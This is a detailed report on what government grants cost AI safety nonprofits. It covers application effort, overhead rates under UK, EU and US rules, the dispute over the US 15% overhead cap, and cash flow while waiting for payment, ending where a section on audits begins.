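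Small grants can be poor value because the work of applying does not shrink in proportion to the money. In the British survey, the median applicant spent 15 days on an application whether the grant was in the smallest quarter or the largest. At £400 a day, that costs £6,000. If one application in four succeeds, each award takes £24,000 of work, which is nearly half of a £50,000 grant but only about 5% of a £500,000 one. A funder offering small grants therefore needs a short application form. An Australian health centre that gave grants of around AU$70,000 used short proposals, and its applicants spent about seven days on each one, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*.

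Applying can be useful even when the proposal fails. In the British survey, 80% of applicants said that applying had sharpened their thinking to some extent, and 85% said it had helped them find new collaborators. A nonprofit might also send a rejected proposal to a foundation. However, *Reforming competitive global public health funding* argues that organisations can rarely reuse their proposals, and that small and new organisations have to put substantial resources into just understanding a funder's rules. A university can use that knowledge in hundreds of applications, but the example organisation might make only two or three a year.

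### What one Alignment Project award cost

Suppose a first-stage application to the Alignment Project took five days of work and a full application took 20 more. Using 800 as the number of applications, the total effort was:

(800 × 5) + (101 × 20) = 6,020 days

Applicants therefore spent a combined total of about 100 days for each of the 60 awards, worth £40,000 at £400 a day. If AISI had asked all 800 applicants for a full application at the start, they would have spent 25 days each, or about 333 days per award, worth £133,000. The shortlist therefore saved applicants about 70% of the work, assuming it didn't lead them to spend longer on the first stage.

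For all 60 awards, the two-stage process cost applicants about £2.4 million, or 9% of the £27 million fund. A single stage would have cost them £8 million, or 30%. Pollitt and colleagues estimated a cost of 13% for the British schemes they studied. That figure includes the time of reviewers and panel members, but applicants bore 89% of it. The Alignment Project's applicants may therefore have wasted no more effort overall than applicants to those schemes, even though their odds of winning were much lower.

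The assumptions look plausible but could be wrong in either direction. Five days for the first stage is slightly less than applicants spent on the short Australian proposals. The 20 days for a full application is consistent with AISI's process, in which shortlisted applicants had four weeks to work on it with a "research sponsor". But the total of 25 days is well below the 38 days for a new Australian health proposal. If the first stage took seven days and the second another 34, applicants would spend about 150 days per award.

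The time spent per award could also be much lower. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed applicants to Freiraum, a German scheme for innovation in higher education. Applicants and their collaborators spent about 11 hours on a one-page expression of interest and 72 hours on a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters. If applications to the Alignment Project took as long, its applicants would together have spent only about 33 days per award.

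The £40,000 average includes work on unsuccessful applications. An organisation that won at its first attempt would have spent only £10,000, and one that failed at the first stage would have lost £2,000. An applicant with average odds could expect to spend about 7.5 days, or £3,000, because it would probably not reach the second stage. Once shortlisted, it could spend another £8,000 for a 59% chance of a grant averaging £450,000, so nearly any organisation that still wanted to do the project should have continued.

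If two of the safety nonprofits a donor supports compete for the same grant, the donor may be paying for both proposals, even though at most one can win.

### Why competition uses up so much effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, used the economic theory of contests to explain why researchers put so much work into proposals. In their model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal, *x*, to write. The researcher's expected payoff is:

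(*v* + *v₀*) × *η(x)* − (1 − *k*) × *c(v, x)*

Here *η(x)* is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, *v₀* is the private benefit of winning, such as prestige or a promotion, and *c(v, x)* is the research that the applicant could have done instead of writing the proposal. Writing also clarifies the applicant's ideas, which makes up for a share *k* of that lost research.

A strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than a bad one, so proposals help the funder find the good ideas. But how strong a proposal must be to win depends on the competing proposals. If reviewers judge perfectly and the funder can support the best 15% of ideas, the winners must write proposals so strong that the next-best researcher would not find it worthwhile to match them. If the funder can instead support only a handful, the next-best idea is almost as valuable as the winning ones, so the winners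 must work much harder to stay ahead. With one award and very many applicants, the effort of writing proposals offsets the whole scientific value of the grant.

Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste a little, because the best applicants have less reason to keep polishing their proposals if more polishing does not reliably impress reviewers. Prestige increases the waste, because it makes researchers compete harder without making their projects more valuable. This matters for safety nonprofits that want a government grant partly for the public standing it brings.

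Gross and Bergstrom's model shows how waste can grow, but it does not measure that waste, because they chose its numbers for illustration. Surveys that put the cost of applying at 13% or 14% of the money awarded suggest that ordinary grant schemes are far from the worst case, although the money awarded is not the same as the value of the research.

Applicants' effort is predicted to depend on the prize and the number of awards, not on the length of the form. This prediction is especially relevant to the calculation for the Alignment Project, and two cases support it. In 2012 two NSF biology divisions introduced a short first stage, partly to save applicants work, but the total workload hardly changed and NSF later dropped it. Australia's health funder simplified its application form, yet applicants' total time rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014 (Medical Xpress, *Grant preparation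 blowout despite simplified NHMRC process*, 2015).

So the Alignment Project's shortlist may have saved less than 70% of the work. Applicants who knew that most of them would fail at the first stage had good reason to spend more than five days on that stage. But the short Australian and German forms took less time than full proposals usually do, so the length of a form probably matters more than the model implies.

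### AI-written applications

AI makes it easier to write a polished proposal, which lets organisations apply more often. UKRI said in September 2026 that some of its calls were attracting very high numbers of applications, leading to intense competition and low success rates. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that people have partly blamed AI for this, but that tighter budgets have also left researchers competing for fewer opportunities. It is hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI.

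A small nonprofit may gain more from AI than a university does, because it has no grants office to draft budgets and data plans. But other applicants have the same tools. If the contest model is right, applicants will mostly use them to write better proposals or more of them, and total effort will fall less than they hope. AI could also make weak ideas almost as easy to present well as good ones, so reviewers would learn less from the text. They might then rely more on interviews or past results, and relying on past results would hurt newcomers.

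Funders have started to use AI too. In summer 2026, CRANE, a British academic network for cybersecurity research, ran a call named *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* with money from a UKRI research council. It offered about £580,000 in total and at most £50,000 per project. The call overlapped with AI safety because it covered the integrity of AI systems and the security of autonomous ones, but only organisations already eligible for that council's funding could apply.

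CRANE used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had assessed them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September. Academics objected, and within two weeks CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The projects were due to start between October and December and finish by June 2027, so the second review could leave the winners with little time to prepare.

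UKRI has been more cautious. It plans to run AI on past applications and compare the results with the decisions people made, which puts no current applicant at risk. This is a sensible test, but it can only show whether the AI's choices match the past panels' choices, not whether either set of choices favoured the best research.

From October 2026, UKRI will also test having staff reject some applications before expert review, interview applicants for higher-risk awards, and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Distributed review moves work from outside experts to applicants. Freiraum's reviewers needed about 1.9 hours per proposal, so reviewing ten would take the example organisation two or three days.

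UKRI wants to make larger and longer awards for government priorities. Applicants would write fewer proposals, but each rejection would matter more. A nonprofit with 12 staff might also be too small to lead such a project.

### Caps and lotteries

The simplest way for a funder to reduce applications is to limit how many each institution may submit. UKRI allowed only one application per lead organisation in a recent doctoral training call. In another, it based each institution's limit on how many staff the institution had entered in the national assessment of university research.

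A limit of one proposal per institution would rarely constrain the example organisation, and it could improve the organisation's odds by stopping a big university from sending ten. However, the limit would make it harder for the organisation to join a university's bid, because the university would have to choose that bid over its own researchers' other ideas. Salmon points out that caps also move some of the selection work to institutions, which may be worse at it than the funder.

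A lottery deals more directly with the waste that Gross and Bergstrom describe. In their version, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Applicants then need a proposal good enough to enter the draw, not one that beats nearly all the others. If 45% of proposals qualify, the lottery is as efficient as an ordinary competition that funds 45%, even if the funder can afford only 15%. However, the average winning project is less valuable, because the funder no longer tries to pick the best.

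A lottery would have done little for the Alignment Project at its second stage, where most applicants won anyway. It would have helped more at the first stage, where AISI had to cut more than 800 proposals to 101.

Freiraum holds its lottery at the expression-of-interest stage, before any peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest and drew 500 eligible ones at random. Those applicants submitted 461 full proposals, and Freiraum funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the process cost 8.4% of the money available, compared with 26.3% for a competition in which applicants wrote full proposals from the start. The second figure comes from a simulation based partly on how many applicants said they would have submitted a full proposal without the lottery.

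This kind of lottery could help a safety nonprofit that has good ideas but no record of winning grants, since a famous university gets no advantage in the draw. But a brilliant proposal is as likely to lose the draw as a poor one, and only 2.5% of the original applicants received money. Applicants were almost evenly divided, with 49.6% preferring the lottery and 47.8% a conventional competition. Valued at £400 a day, their work on both stages came to about £33,000 per award, not much less than the Alignment Project's £40,000. With a 2.5% chance per attempt, the example organisation would need about 28 attempts to have an even chance of winning once, so it could not plan its payroll around such a grant.

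## Overhead: how much of the real cost a grant pays

A nonprofit can win a government grant and still lose money on the project, because many funders limit what they pay towards indirect costs such as rent and accounting. The example organisation's project costs £500,000 in full. A grant would pay between £400,000 and the whole amount, depending on the funder, and donors would usually have to cover any shortfall.

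### How an indirect cost rate works

It is hard to say exactly how much of an organisation's rent or accounting belongs to one project. Organisations therefore estimate each project's share with an indirect cost rate:

indirect cost rate = pool ÷ base

The pool is everything the organisation spends on indirect costs in a year. The base is a measure of its project spending, such as all direct costs or staff pay alone. A project's share of the pool is the rate multiplied by the project's own base.

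The example organisation has £400,000 of indirect costs and £1.6 million of direct costs. If £1 million of the direct costs is pay, it can calculate its rate in two ways:

£400,000 ÷ £1.6 million of direct costs = 25%

£400,000 ÷ £1 million of pay = 40%

For the planned project, both rates give £100,000, because the project splits its money between pay and other costs in the same proportions as the whole organisation. For a project that spent £100,000 on pay and £300,000 on computing, the first rate would still give £100,000, but the second would give only £40,000.

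The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for that project. Extra researchers need desks, managers and someone to run the payroll, whereas a larger cloud computing bill takes little more office work than a small one. A funder that pays overhead as a percentage of all direct costs is therefore generous to research that spends heavily on computing.

### What the standard rules pay

The Alignment Project covered 100% of eligible costs and offered three options for overhead, according to its *Cost Guidance*. Applicants could claim nothing, claim 20% of their labour costs, or calculate a figure for AISI to review. The 20% option needed no further documents, so AISI could process a successful application much faster. It would pay the example organisation £50,000, half of the project's indirect costs.

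Calculating the real figure could bring in up to £50,000 more, which would justify a lot of accounting work. The organisation might not get all of it, though. The Alignment Project did not let grantees use its money to seek more funding, so the grant could not pay for staff time spent on the next application. It also excluded contingency costs. Foreign grantees had to convert their budgets into pounds on the day they applied, and AISI paid them in pounds, so an American nonprofit would lose money if the pound then fell against the dollar.

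Horizon Europe's flat 25% is more generous and would pay the example organisation £100,000, equal to its real indirect costs. Under the European Commission's *HE MGA — Multi & Mono* (2026), the standard agreement for actual-cost grants, cloud computing counts towards the base, but subcontracting does not. If the organisation paid another laboratory £100,000 to do part of the research, its overhead payment would fall to £75,000.

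Under Horizon Europe, buying computers is less attractive than renting them, because by default the Commission pays only for depreciation, the value that equipment loses during the project. A £60,000 server with a four-year life would add £15,000 to the direct costs of a one-year project.

The American rules are in eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), usually called the Uniform Guidance. An organisation that has not negotiated an overhead rate with the government may charge a "de minimis" rate of up to 15% of its modified total direct costs. This base includes pay, supplies, services and travel, but only the first $50,000 of each subaward. It leaves out equipment, rental costs and payments to support participants, such as travel allowances for people attending a workshop.

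The example organisation would receive £60,000 for overhead if all £400,000 of its direct costs counted. Computing bought as a cloud service should count, but a server that costs $10,000 or more (about £7,500) is normally classed as equipment, which does not. If the organisation spent £100,000 on such servers, its base would fall to £300,000 and its overhead payment to £45,000. Leasing whole machines might not help, since rental costs do not count either, so the organisation should ask the agency how to classify leases.

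The excluded costs can still create administrative work. OCED's *De Minimis Indirect Cost Rate Guidance* (2024), written for applicants to this clean-energy office in the US Department of Energy, says that subawards and large purchases need a lot of supervision. A nonprofit that leads a project and passes most of the money to partners could therefore be badly underpaid for its overhead.

### Negotiating an American rate

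A nonprofit can instead negotiate a rate based on its own accounts. Federal agencies must generally accept this rate, and so must a university that gives the nonprofit a subaward of federal money. If the example organisation negotiated a rate of 25% of its direct costs, it would receive £100,000 for the project's overhead, £40,000 more than at the de minimis rate. It would receive somewhat less if its overhead included costs that the government does not allow, such as bad debts.

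A negotiated rate brings in more money but takes more work. The organisation normally has to submit a new proposal every year, and the government can audit it. The parties usually agree a provisional rate and adjust the claims once they know the actual costs. According to OCED, many organisations hire consultants to help. The de minimis rate needs no documents to justify it, and the government does not adjust it later.

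Suppose negotiating and maintaining a rate costs £20,000 a year. A 25% rate is 10 percentage points above the de minimis rate, so the example organisation needs £200,000 a year of direct costs on federal grants to break even. Negotiating is therefore worthwhile for this project, but probably not for a small subaward.

A nonprofit cannot use the de minimis rate on a cost-reimbursement contract that it holds directly with the federal government. Kitware's defence contract with DARPA is of this type, so a nonprofit bidding for similar work would need to establish its actual indirect costs.

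### How the mix of costs changes the ranking

The table compares the planned project with one that also has £400,000 of direct costs but spends less on computing. It assumes that all direct costs count towards the base and that indirect costs stay at £100,000.

| Rule | Paid towards indirect costs: £250,000 pay, £150,000 computing and travel | Paid towards indirect costs: £350,000 pay, £50,000 computing and travel |
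|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | £50,000 | £70,000 |
| US de minimis rate, 15% | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Negotiated US rate of 25% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Horizon Europe, 25% | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The Alignment Project's labour option pays less overhead than the US de minimis rate for the planned project but more for the second one. The two pay the same amount when salaries make up 75% of direct costs, and the labour option pays more above that share. A policy group that spends nearly everything on salaries would therefore receive more under the labour option, while a laboratory that trains models would receive more under the US rate.

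### UKRI's 80%

UKRI usually pays 80% of a project's full cost, including indirect costs. If the example organisation used its own figures, it would receive £400,000 for its £500,000 project. This equals its direct costs, so in effect UKRI would pay nothing towards overhead.

The organisation could do much better with standard overhead rates. According to UKRI's *Funding assurance programme*, independent research organisations can use these rates if they average less than £3 million a year in publicly funded research income. For 2025–26, the standard rates were £57,503 per full-time member of staff for indirect costs and £7,328 for premises other than laboratories. If three researchers worked on the project full-time, the calculation would be:

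3 × (£57,503 + £7,328) = £194,493 of overhead

80% × (£400,000 + £194,493) = about £475,600

UKRI would then pay all but £24,400 of the project's real cost. The standard rates are the lower quartile of universities' own rates, but still nearly twice the example organisation's real overhead. So a funder that pays 80% of full cost can cover more of a small nonprofit's real costs than one that pays 100% of eligible costs plus a little for overhead.

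However, UKRI does not pay for basic computing equipment, and the organisation would first have to qualify as an independent research organisation. UKRI's *Organisation eligibility* shows that charities can qualify. UKRI added the Wildfowl and Wetlands Trust to its list of these organisations in November 2026.

### Who fills the gap

UKRI expects the institution that hosts a project to pay the other 20% from its own resources. Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) argues that efficiency savings would fall far short of closing this gap. Universities partly fill it with money from their other activities. A safety nonprofit has no tuition fees to draw on, so it usually needs donations.

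Those donations have to be flexible, because a foundation grant restricted to another project cannot be used for this project's share of the rent. With the Alignment Project's labour option, the example organisation would need £50,000 of general support to complete its £500,000 project, which a donor who wanted the research done might consider good value.

But the gap grows as the organisation wins more grants. If it funded all its research with grants of this kind, it would still need £200,000 a year from donors, or £160,000 at the US de minimis rate.

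Applicants sometimes widen the gap themselves. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) describes how universities understate costs to make a proposal look more competitive. They may also budget less staff time for the same work to fit a funding limit. UKRI has said that it does not expect institutions to contribute their own money by default, so a nonprofit's offer to do so may not impress reviewers.

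A better way to reduce the gap is to check whether some overhead is really a direct cost. The Alignment Project let applicants count a project manager as direct staff if that person directly supported the project. Suppose £30,000 of the example organisation's indirect costs for this project is such a manager's pay. Direct costs would rise to £430,000, including £280,000 of pay, and the labour option would add £56,000. The grant would then pay £486,000, reducing the gap from £50,000 to £14,000.

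The American rules also let an organisation charge a grant directly for administrative staff who are integral to the project, but it must be able to link them to that project and must not charge the same pay again as overhead. It must also treat similar costs consistently, so it cannot count its managers as direct staff only when that brings in more money.

### The American dispute over 15% caps

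American universities usually negotiate their own overhead rates, often well above 15%. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would pay all of them a flat 15% rate. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and NSF then announced their own 15% caps, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

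The government argued that spending less on administration would leave more for research. Critics of overhead spending could cite past audits that had found inflated overhead and spending on personal perks. The universities replied that research depends on costs that they cannot assign to one project. The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the same point in *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026), and adds that institutions have relied on negotiated rates for decades. A cap would not remove those costs. If a university with a 50% rate ran a project with £400,000 of direct costs eligible for overhead, the cap would reduce its overhead payment from £200,000 to £60,000.

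Both sides may be partly right. Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* reports on a study by Anthony Le and his coauthors. They examined 1996 accounting standards that made universities separate direct from indirect costs more consistently. Research became cheaper, with no observable fall in publications or patents. The researchers think this happened mainly because NIH could better identify wasteful applications. If so, there was money to save, but better accounting could save it without a uniform cap.

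According to Nonprofit Issues' *First Circuit affirms NIH stoppages*, 22 states, five medical associations and 16 universities and higher education associations sued over the NIH cap. A federal court blocked the cap in March 2025 and made the block permanent in April. Courts also blocked the other three caps, so negotiated rates did not change that year.

On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against the NIH rate cap. The court found that the cap violated both the health department's own regulations and a condition that Congress had put in the department's spending law every year since 2018 (Venable, *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful*, 2026).

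Congress had adopted that condition after the first Trump administration proposed a 10% cap in 2017. Congress rejected the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding*. In its 2019 budget proposal, the administration acknowledged that the law now prohibited such a change and asked Congress to remove the prohibition. Congress instead renewed the prohibition, as the judges noted in passages quoted by Law & Crime. This made it hard for the government to argue in 2025 that NIH could impose a cap by itself.

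The administration did not take the NIH case to the Supreme Court, and it dropped its appeals in the other three. In August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay a university association's legal fees in the Pentagon case, as Thomas and Scarcella (2026) reported in *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research funds*.

Negotiated rates were therefore still in force in late 2026, but the president's budget request for 2027 again included a 15% cap. A proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules would keep the rate system but have agencies favour institutions with lower indirect cost rates when all else is equal. Congress had kept the existing system for 2026 while asking agencies to discuss alternatives. One is the FAIR model, designed by a group of research associations, which would use more precise budgets and accounts to calculate what research costs an institution.

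Congress had not settled the 2027 spending bills by late November, and temporary funding was due to end on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Protection against an NIH cap depends partly on these bills. If Congress dropped its condition, the health department's regulations would still block a cap, but the department could try to rewrite them.

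### What a cap would mean for a small nonprofit

A 15% cap would cost a nonprofit nothing if it already used the de minimis rate. It would mainly remove the chance to negotiate a higher rate, which is worth £40,000 on the example organisation's project. The cap could also affect nonprofits indirectly, because a university that lost much of its overhead money might cut the grants office that manages its subawards and so become less willing to take on small partners.

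The law that protects universities from the NIH cap has hurt some small organisations. In April 2026, NIH (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the 15% de minimis rate because the year's spending law required it to keep its older rules on indirect costs. MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* now gives the limit for NIH money as 10%. At that rate, the example organisation would receive £40,000, which is £20,000 less than from most other agencies. Few AI safety nonprofits do medical research, but the change could affect one that studies how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

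### What nonprofits really spend on overhead

Whether 15% is enough depends on an organisation's real overhead, and there is little good evidence on this for research nonprofits. According to OCED, the federal government set the de minimis rate at up to 15% because it saw little risk that recipients would get more than their actual indirect costs. This suggests officials think most organisations spend more than 15% on overhead, but it is a judgement about risk and not a measurement.

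Whether the de minimis rate would cover FAR.AI's overhead depends on how much of its premises costs count as overhead. In its 2024 accounts, reported management and general costs were about 14.5% of its other spending, which the de minimis rate would roughly cover. If all its premises costs also counted, its overhead rate would be about 23%, and the de minimis rate would leave roughly a third of its overhead unpaid. The actual rate is probably between the two, since other researchers use some of the space.

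Smaller organisations may have higher overhead rates because some costs hardly shrink with size. If accounting, insurance and legal advice cost £60,000 a year, they add less than 4 percentage points to the rate of an organisation with £1.6 million of direct costs, but 15 points to the rate of one with £400,000. For the smaller organisation, these costs would use up the entire de minimis rate and leave nothing for rent.

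## Waiting for decisions and for payment

A nonprofit that wins a government grant often waits months for the decision and then months more for the money. It has to pay its researchers during the second wait, so even a grant that covers a project's full cost can leave the nonprofit short of cash.

### From deadline to decision

The Alignment Project planned to decide on grants within ten weeks of its first deadline. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the AI Security Institute intended to choose a shortlist within a week. Shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to finish their full proposals and would hear the result between 5 and 19 November.

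AISI announced the winners on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date, though it may have told them privately before then. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the announcement came at the end of an AI summit in India, alongside news that the two companies were joining the fund. The government may have saved the announcement for the summit. But AISI had also allowed only a week to sort through the applications and received more than 800, so the decisions themselves may well have been late.

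| Funder | Planned time from deadline to decision | What happens before the first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 8 to 10 weeks | About a month to sign and start, then a month of work and a claim |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Up to about 10 weeks from application | The same |
| NSF | About 6 months | The grantee can often draw money as soon as the project starts |
| Horizon Europe | Up to 5 months | Up to 3 months to sign, then an advance |

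NSF has traditionally aimed to answer most applicants within six months. Horizon Europe aims to tell applicants the result within five months of the application deadline and to sign the grant within eight. Events can cause funders to miss these targets. NSF depends on yearly spending bills. Congress had passed none of them when the 2026 fiscal year began, which caused a 42-day funding gap from 1 October to 11 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*.

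Private funders can be slow too. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies support, named 11 grantees about a year after its calls for proposals in late 2024. The grantees shared more than $5 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Coefficient Giving, by contrast, confirmed Resolution's $160 million in six weeks.

Slow decisions are especially awkward in AI research. Suppose the example organisation had applied to the Alignment Project in September 2025 and not heard back until 20 February 2026. With two weeks to sign the agreement and two more to start, it would have begun around 20 March and finished its 12-month project 18 months after writing the proposal. By then, tests designed around the models of September 2025 could be of little interest. Mathematical work on alignment would probably have stayed relevant for longer.

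A nonprofit can reduce this problem by describing its method in the proposal and choosing the models when work starts. It should also ask how easily it can change the plan later. The AI Security Institute expected grantees to have monthly calls with a research sponsor, which would be a natural time to agree on a change. It is harder to keep people available, because a researcher the nonprofit hopes to hire may take another job long before the funder decides.

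### How funders pay

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports its progress against agreed milestones. If an experiment takes longer than planned, a missed milestone could also delay the money for salaries.

This is still better than AISI's first plan for the Challenge Fund, which was to pay only when a project was complete, so that a nonprofit with the maximum grant would have had to spend £200,000 of its own money first. AISI switched to monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants, partly to help smaller organisations with their cash flow. In exceptional cases, both the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project could make one payment in advance.

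American federal grants can be easier for a small organisation to manage, because the rules allow advances as a normal payment method. But grantees must keep the time between receiving the money and spending it as short as possible, according to PocketLaw's *Federal payment*. A nonprofit can therefore draw money shortly before payday, but not a year's funding on the first day.

An agency can also insist on reimbursing expenses rather than pay in advance, for example if it thinks a grantee's finances are too weak, according to *Points to Consider for Reimbursement of Expenses Under Active Grants* from COGR, an association of American research institutions. This protects the government but is hard on nonprofits with weak finances, which most need an advance. The agency must normally reimburse a claim within 30 days, unless it has reason to think the claim is improper. The same limit applies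 to a university that passes federal money on to a nonprofit.

The European Union pays part of a Horizon grant in advance, which it calls pre-financing. The Commission makes later payments after it approves periodic reports. Under the standard grant agreement, it holds back at least 10% of the grant until the end. Another 5% goes into a mutual insurance fund that covers partners who fail to repay money they owe, and the grantee gets this 5% back with the final payment.

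On a €575,000 grant, the example organisation could therefore still be waiting for about €86,000 when its work ends. The partners have 60 days to submit the final report, and the Commission then has 90 days to pay, or longer if it has questions. So Horizon money may arrive longer after the application deadline than AISI money, but most of the wait comes before the organisation has to spend anything.

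### How much cash the example organisation needs

The example organisation's £500,000 project costs about £41,700 a month. Suppose a funder covers the full cost, accepts monthly claims and pays each one two months after the month ends. The payment for January then arrives at the end of March, when the organisation has already spent £125,000.

The January payment does not close the gap. It brings the amount outstanding down to about £83,000, but April's costs push it back up to £125,000 before the next payment. This continues until the project ends, and the last payment arrives two months later. In general:

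cash needed = monthly cost × (months between claims + months until payment)

With monthly claims, the organisation would need £41,700 × (1 + 2), or about £125,000. If the funder accepted only quarterly claims, the organisation would need £41,700 × (3 + 2), or about £208,000.

Three months' reserves for the whole organisation would be £500,000, so one grant on monthly claims would tie up a quarter of them. The table shows what happens if the organisation wins a second, identical grant and payments then arrive three months late.

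| Situation | Cash tied up | Reserves left |
|---|---|---|
| One grant, paid after two months | £125,000 | £375,000 |
| Two grants, both paid after two months | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Two grants, one paid after five months | £375,000 | £125,000 |
| Two grants, both paid after five months | £500,000 | Nothing |

In the last case, the organisation would have no cash left even though both funders owed it money and neither had refused a claim. With £125,000 left, it could run for about three weeks.

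These figures assume that donors have not restricted the reserves to other projects and that the grant covers the project's full cost. If the funder paid only £450,000 towards the project, as the Alignment Project would with its 20% overhead option, the gap would grow by about £4,200 a month and reach £162,500 by the end of the project. Donors would have to cover £50,000 of that permanently.

### Late payments and shutdowns in the United States

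In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to record a written justification for every grant payment, but much of the work fell on grantees. The health department's payment system, which several other agencies also use, began to require an explanation with each payment request. The Treasury's system added the same requirement in May.

Officials can then email further questions under a process called "Defend the Spend". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told grantees that it might ask up to three times before rejecting a request, and that it could not say how long payment would take. COGR's members reported receiving dozens of these emails after requesting NIH money. Some said payments remained pending in the system without any word from the agency.

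Ordinary accounts can be hard to explain in a short text box. In one of COGR's examples, an institution correctly claims $13,500 in July for equipment and a researcher's salary, but its July accounts show only the $10,000 equipment charge, which could easily raise a question. The other $3,500 is salary from June that the institution could not claim until more of the grant became available.

COGR, which campaigns against these checks, does not say how many payments were late or by how long. Its members have far more administrative staff than a safety nonprofit, so a university may be able to answer the questions and wait for the money. A nonprofit with 12 staff might have to take its only finance manager off other work. NSF, the agency most likely to fund such a nonprofit, had not changed its payment process by August 2025, though COGR expected it to do so later.

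In a shutdown, which happens when Congress does not provide funding in time, agencies have to suspend nonessential work and send many employees home. Existing grants remain in force, but there may be nobody to approve a payment claim that needs a decision. If a shutdown as long as the one in autumn 2025 held up every payment on the example organisation's project, the organisation would need about £58,000 more cash.

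Two shorter or narrower shutdowns followed in 2026, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The first lasted from the end of January to 3 February. The second lasted from 14 February to 30 April but affected only the Department of Homeland Security, which is not an obvious funder of most AI safety research. Temporary funding for the whole government expires on 11 December 2026. At the end of November, Congress was discussing another extension, into February or March.

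Temporary funding keeps existing grants going but slows new ones. Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains that agencies generally cannot use temporary funding to start programmes that had no money the year before. They may also delay awards under existing programmes until they know their full-year budget. A nonprofit could therefore wait longer for an NSF decision even if the government never shuts down.

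### The payment rules proposed in May 2026

*Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal from the White House budget office (OMB), would require agencies to check every federal grantee against the Treasury's "Do Not Pay" system before each payment. Once agencies have systems to collect the information, grantees other than states would also have to explain the purpose of each payment and the work it supports.

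Citrin Cooperman's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Uniform Guidance* predicts longer waits for payment as a result. It also says the proposal would abolish fixed amount awards, which pay an agreed sum instead of reimbursing actual costs. That would remove one way for a small grantee to avoid detailed claims.

The bigger danger for cash flow may be a proposed power to suspend grants temporarily. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has already paused payments on some grants and ended others. Under the proposal, an agency could order a grantee to stop work whenever the agency decided that a suspension was in its own interest. OMB argues that suspensions are sometimes necessary to protect federal money, and would require agencies to consider the effects on budgets and schedules.

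OMB modelled this power on a rule for federal contracts, which allows a stoppage of 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. If the example organisation's project stopped for three months, it could probably save on computing and travel, but it would still have £62,500 in pay and £25,000 in overhead to cover. It would have to find other work for the researchers, lay them off, or pay them without knowing whether the grant would resume.

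None of this is in force yet. The temporary funding law bars OMB from finalising the proposal, or a similar one, through 11 December 2026, according to BDO's *More Than a Funding Extension*. Another extension would renew the ban only if Congress included it.

### Ways to cover the gap

An advance is the cheapest solution, but its value depends on how the funder recovers it. If AISI gave the example organisation £125,000 at the start and recovered it only at the end of the grant, the organisation would never have to use its reserves. If AISI instead counted the advance as payment for the first three months, the next payment would arrive at the end of month six, and by then the organisation would again be £125,000 short. The organisation should therefore agree on the recovery terms before it signs.

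American agencies can offer a similar "working capital advance" to grantees that do not qualify for ordinary advances and lack the cash to wait for reimbursement. The advance covers the first period of spending, and the agency reimburses costs after that.

Free computing also narrows the gap. The Alignment Project offered some grantees cloud computing credits as well as cash. If credits covered £100,000 of the example organisation's computing, its cash costs would fall to £400,000 and the gap to £100,000.

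A credit line lets an organisation borrow when it needs to and repay when the grant money arrives. The example organisation's balance would average roughly £100,000, so at 8% interest it would pay about £8,000 a year. It generally could not use American grants to pay this interest, so the money would have to come from donations. A bank may also want security, which a small nonprofit with a rented office may not have.

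A philanthropic funder could make the same loan without interest. It would get its £125,000 back about two months after the project ended and could then lend it to another nonprofit. This is a cheap way for a donor to help safety organisations win public money, since the loan supports a £500,000 project. However, the donor would take on the risk that the government rejects some costs or ends the grant early. The parties should decide in advance who bears that loss, because a nonprofit that still has to repay the loan could end up worse off than if it had never won the grant.

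Starting the second grant three months after the first doesn't reduce the £250,000 the organisation needs once both are running, because each gap lasts as long as its project. To avoid needing that much, the organisation would have to delay the second project until the first had finished and the final payments had arrived. But even a short delay lets the organisation see how promptly the first funder pays before committing more of its reserves. The AI Security Institute preferred projects to start soon after signing but would consider later dates, such as March 2026, if applicants explained why they needed them.

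## Checks, reporting and audits

Government funders check a nonprofit before they pay it and can audit it for years afterwards. Meeting the terms of one £500,000 British grant might take the example organisation about 55 working days, or £22,000 of staff time at £400 a day. A grant a tenth of the size would require much of the same work.

### Checks before an award

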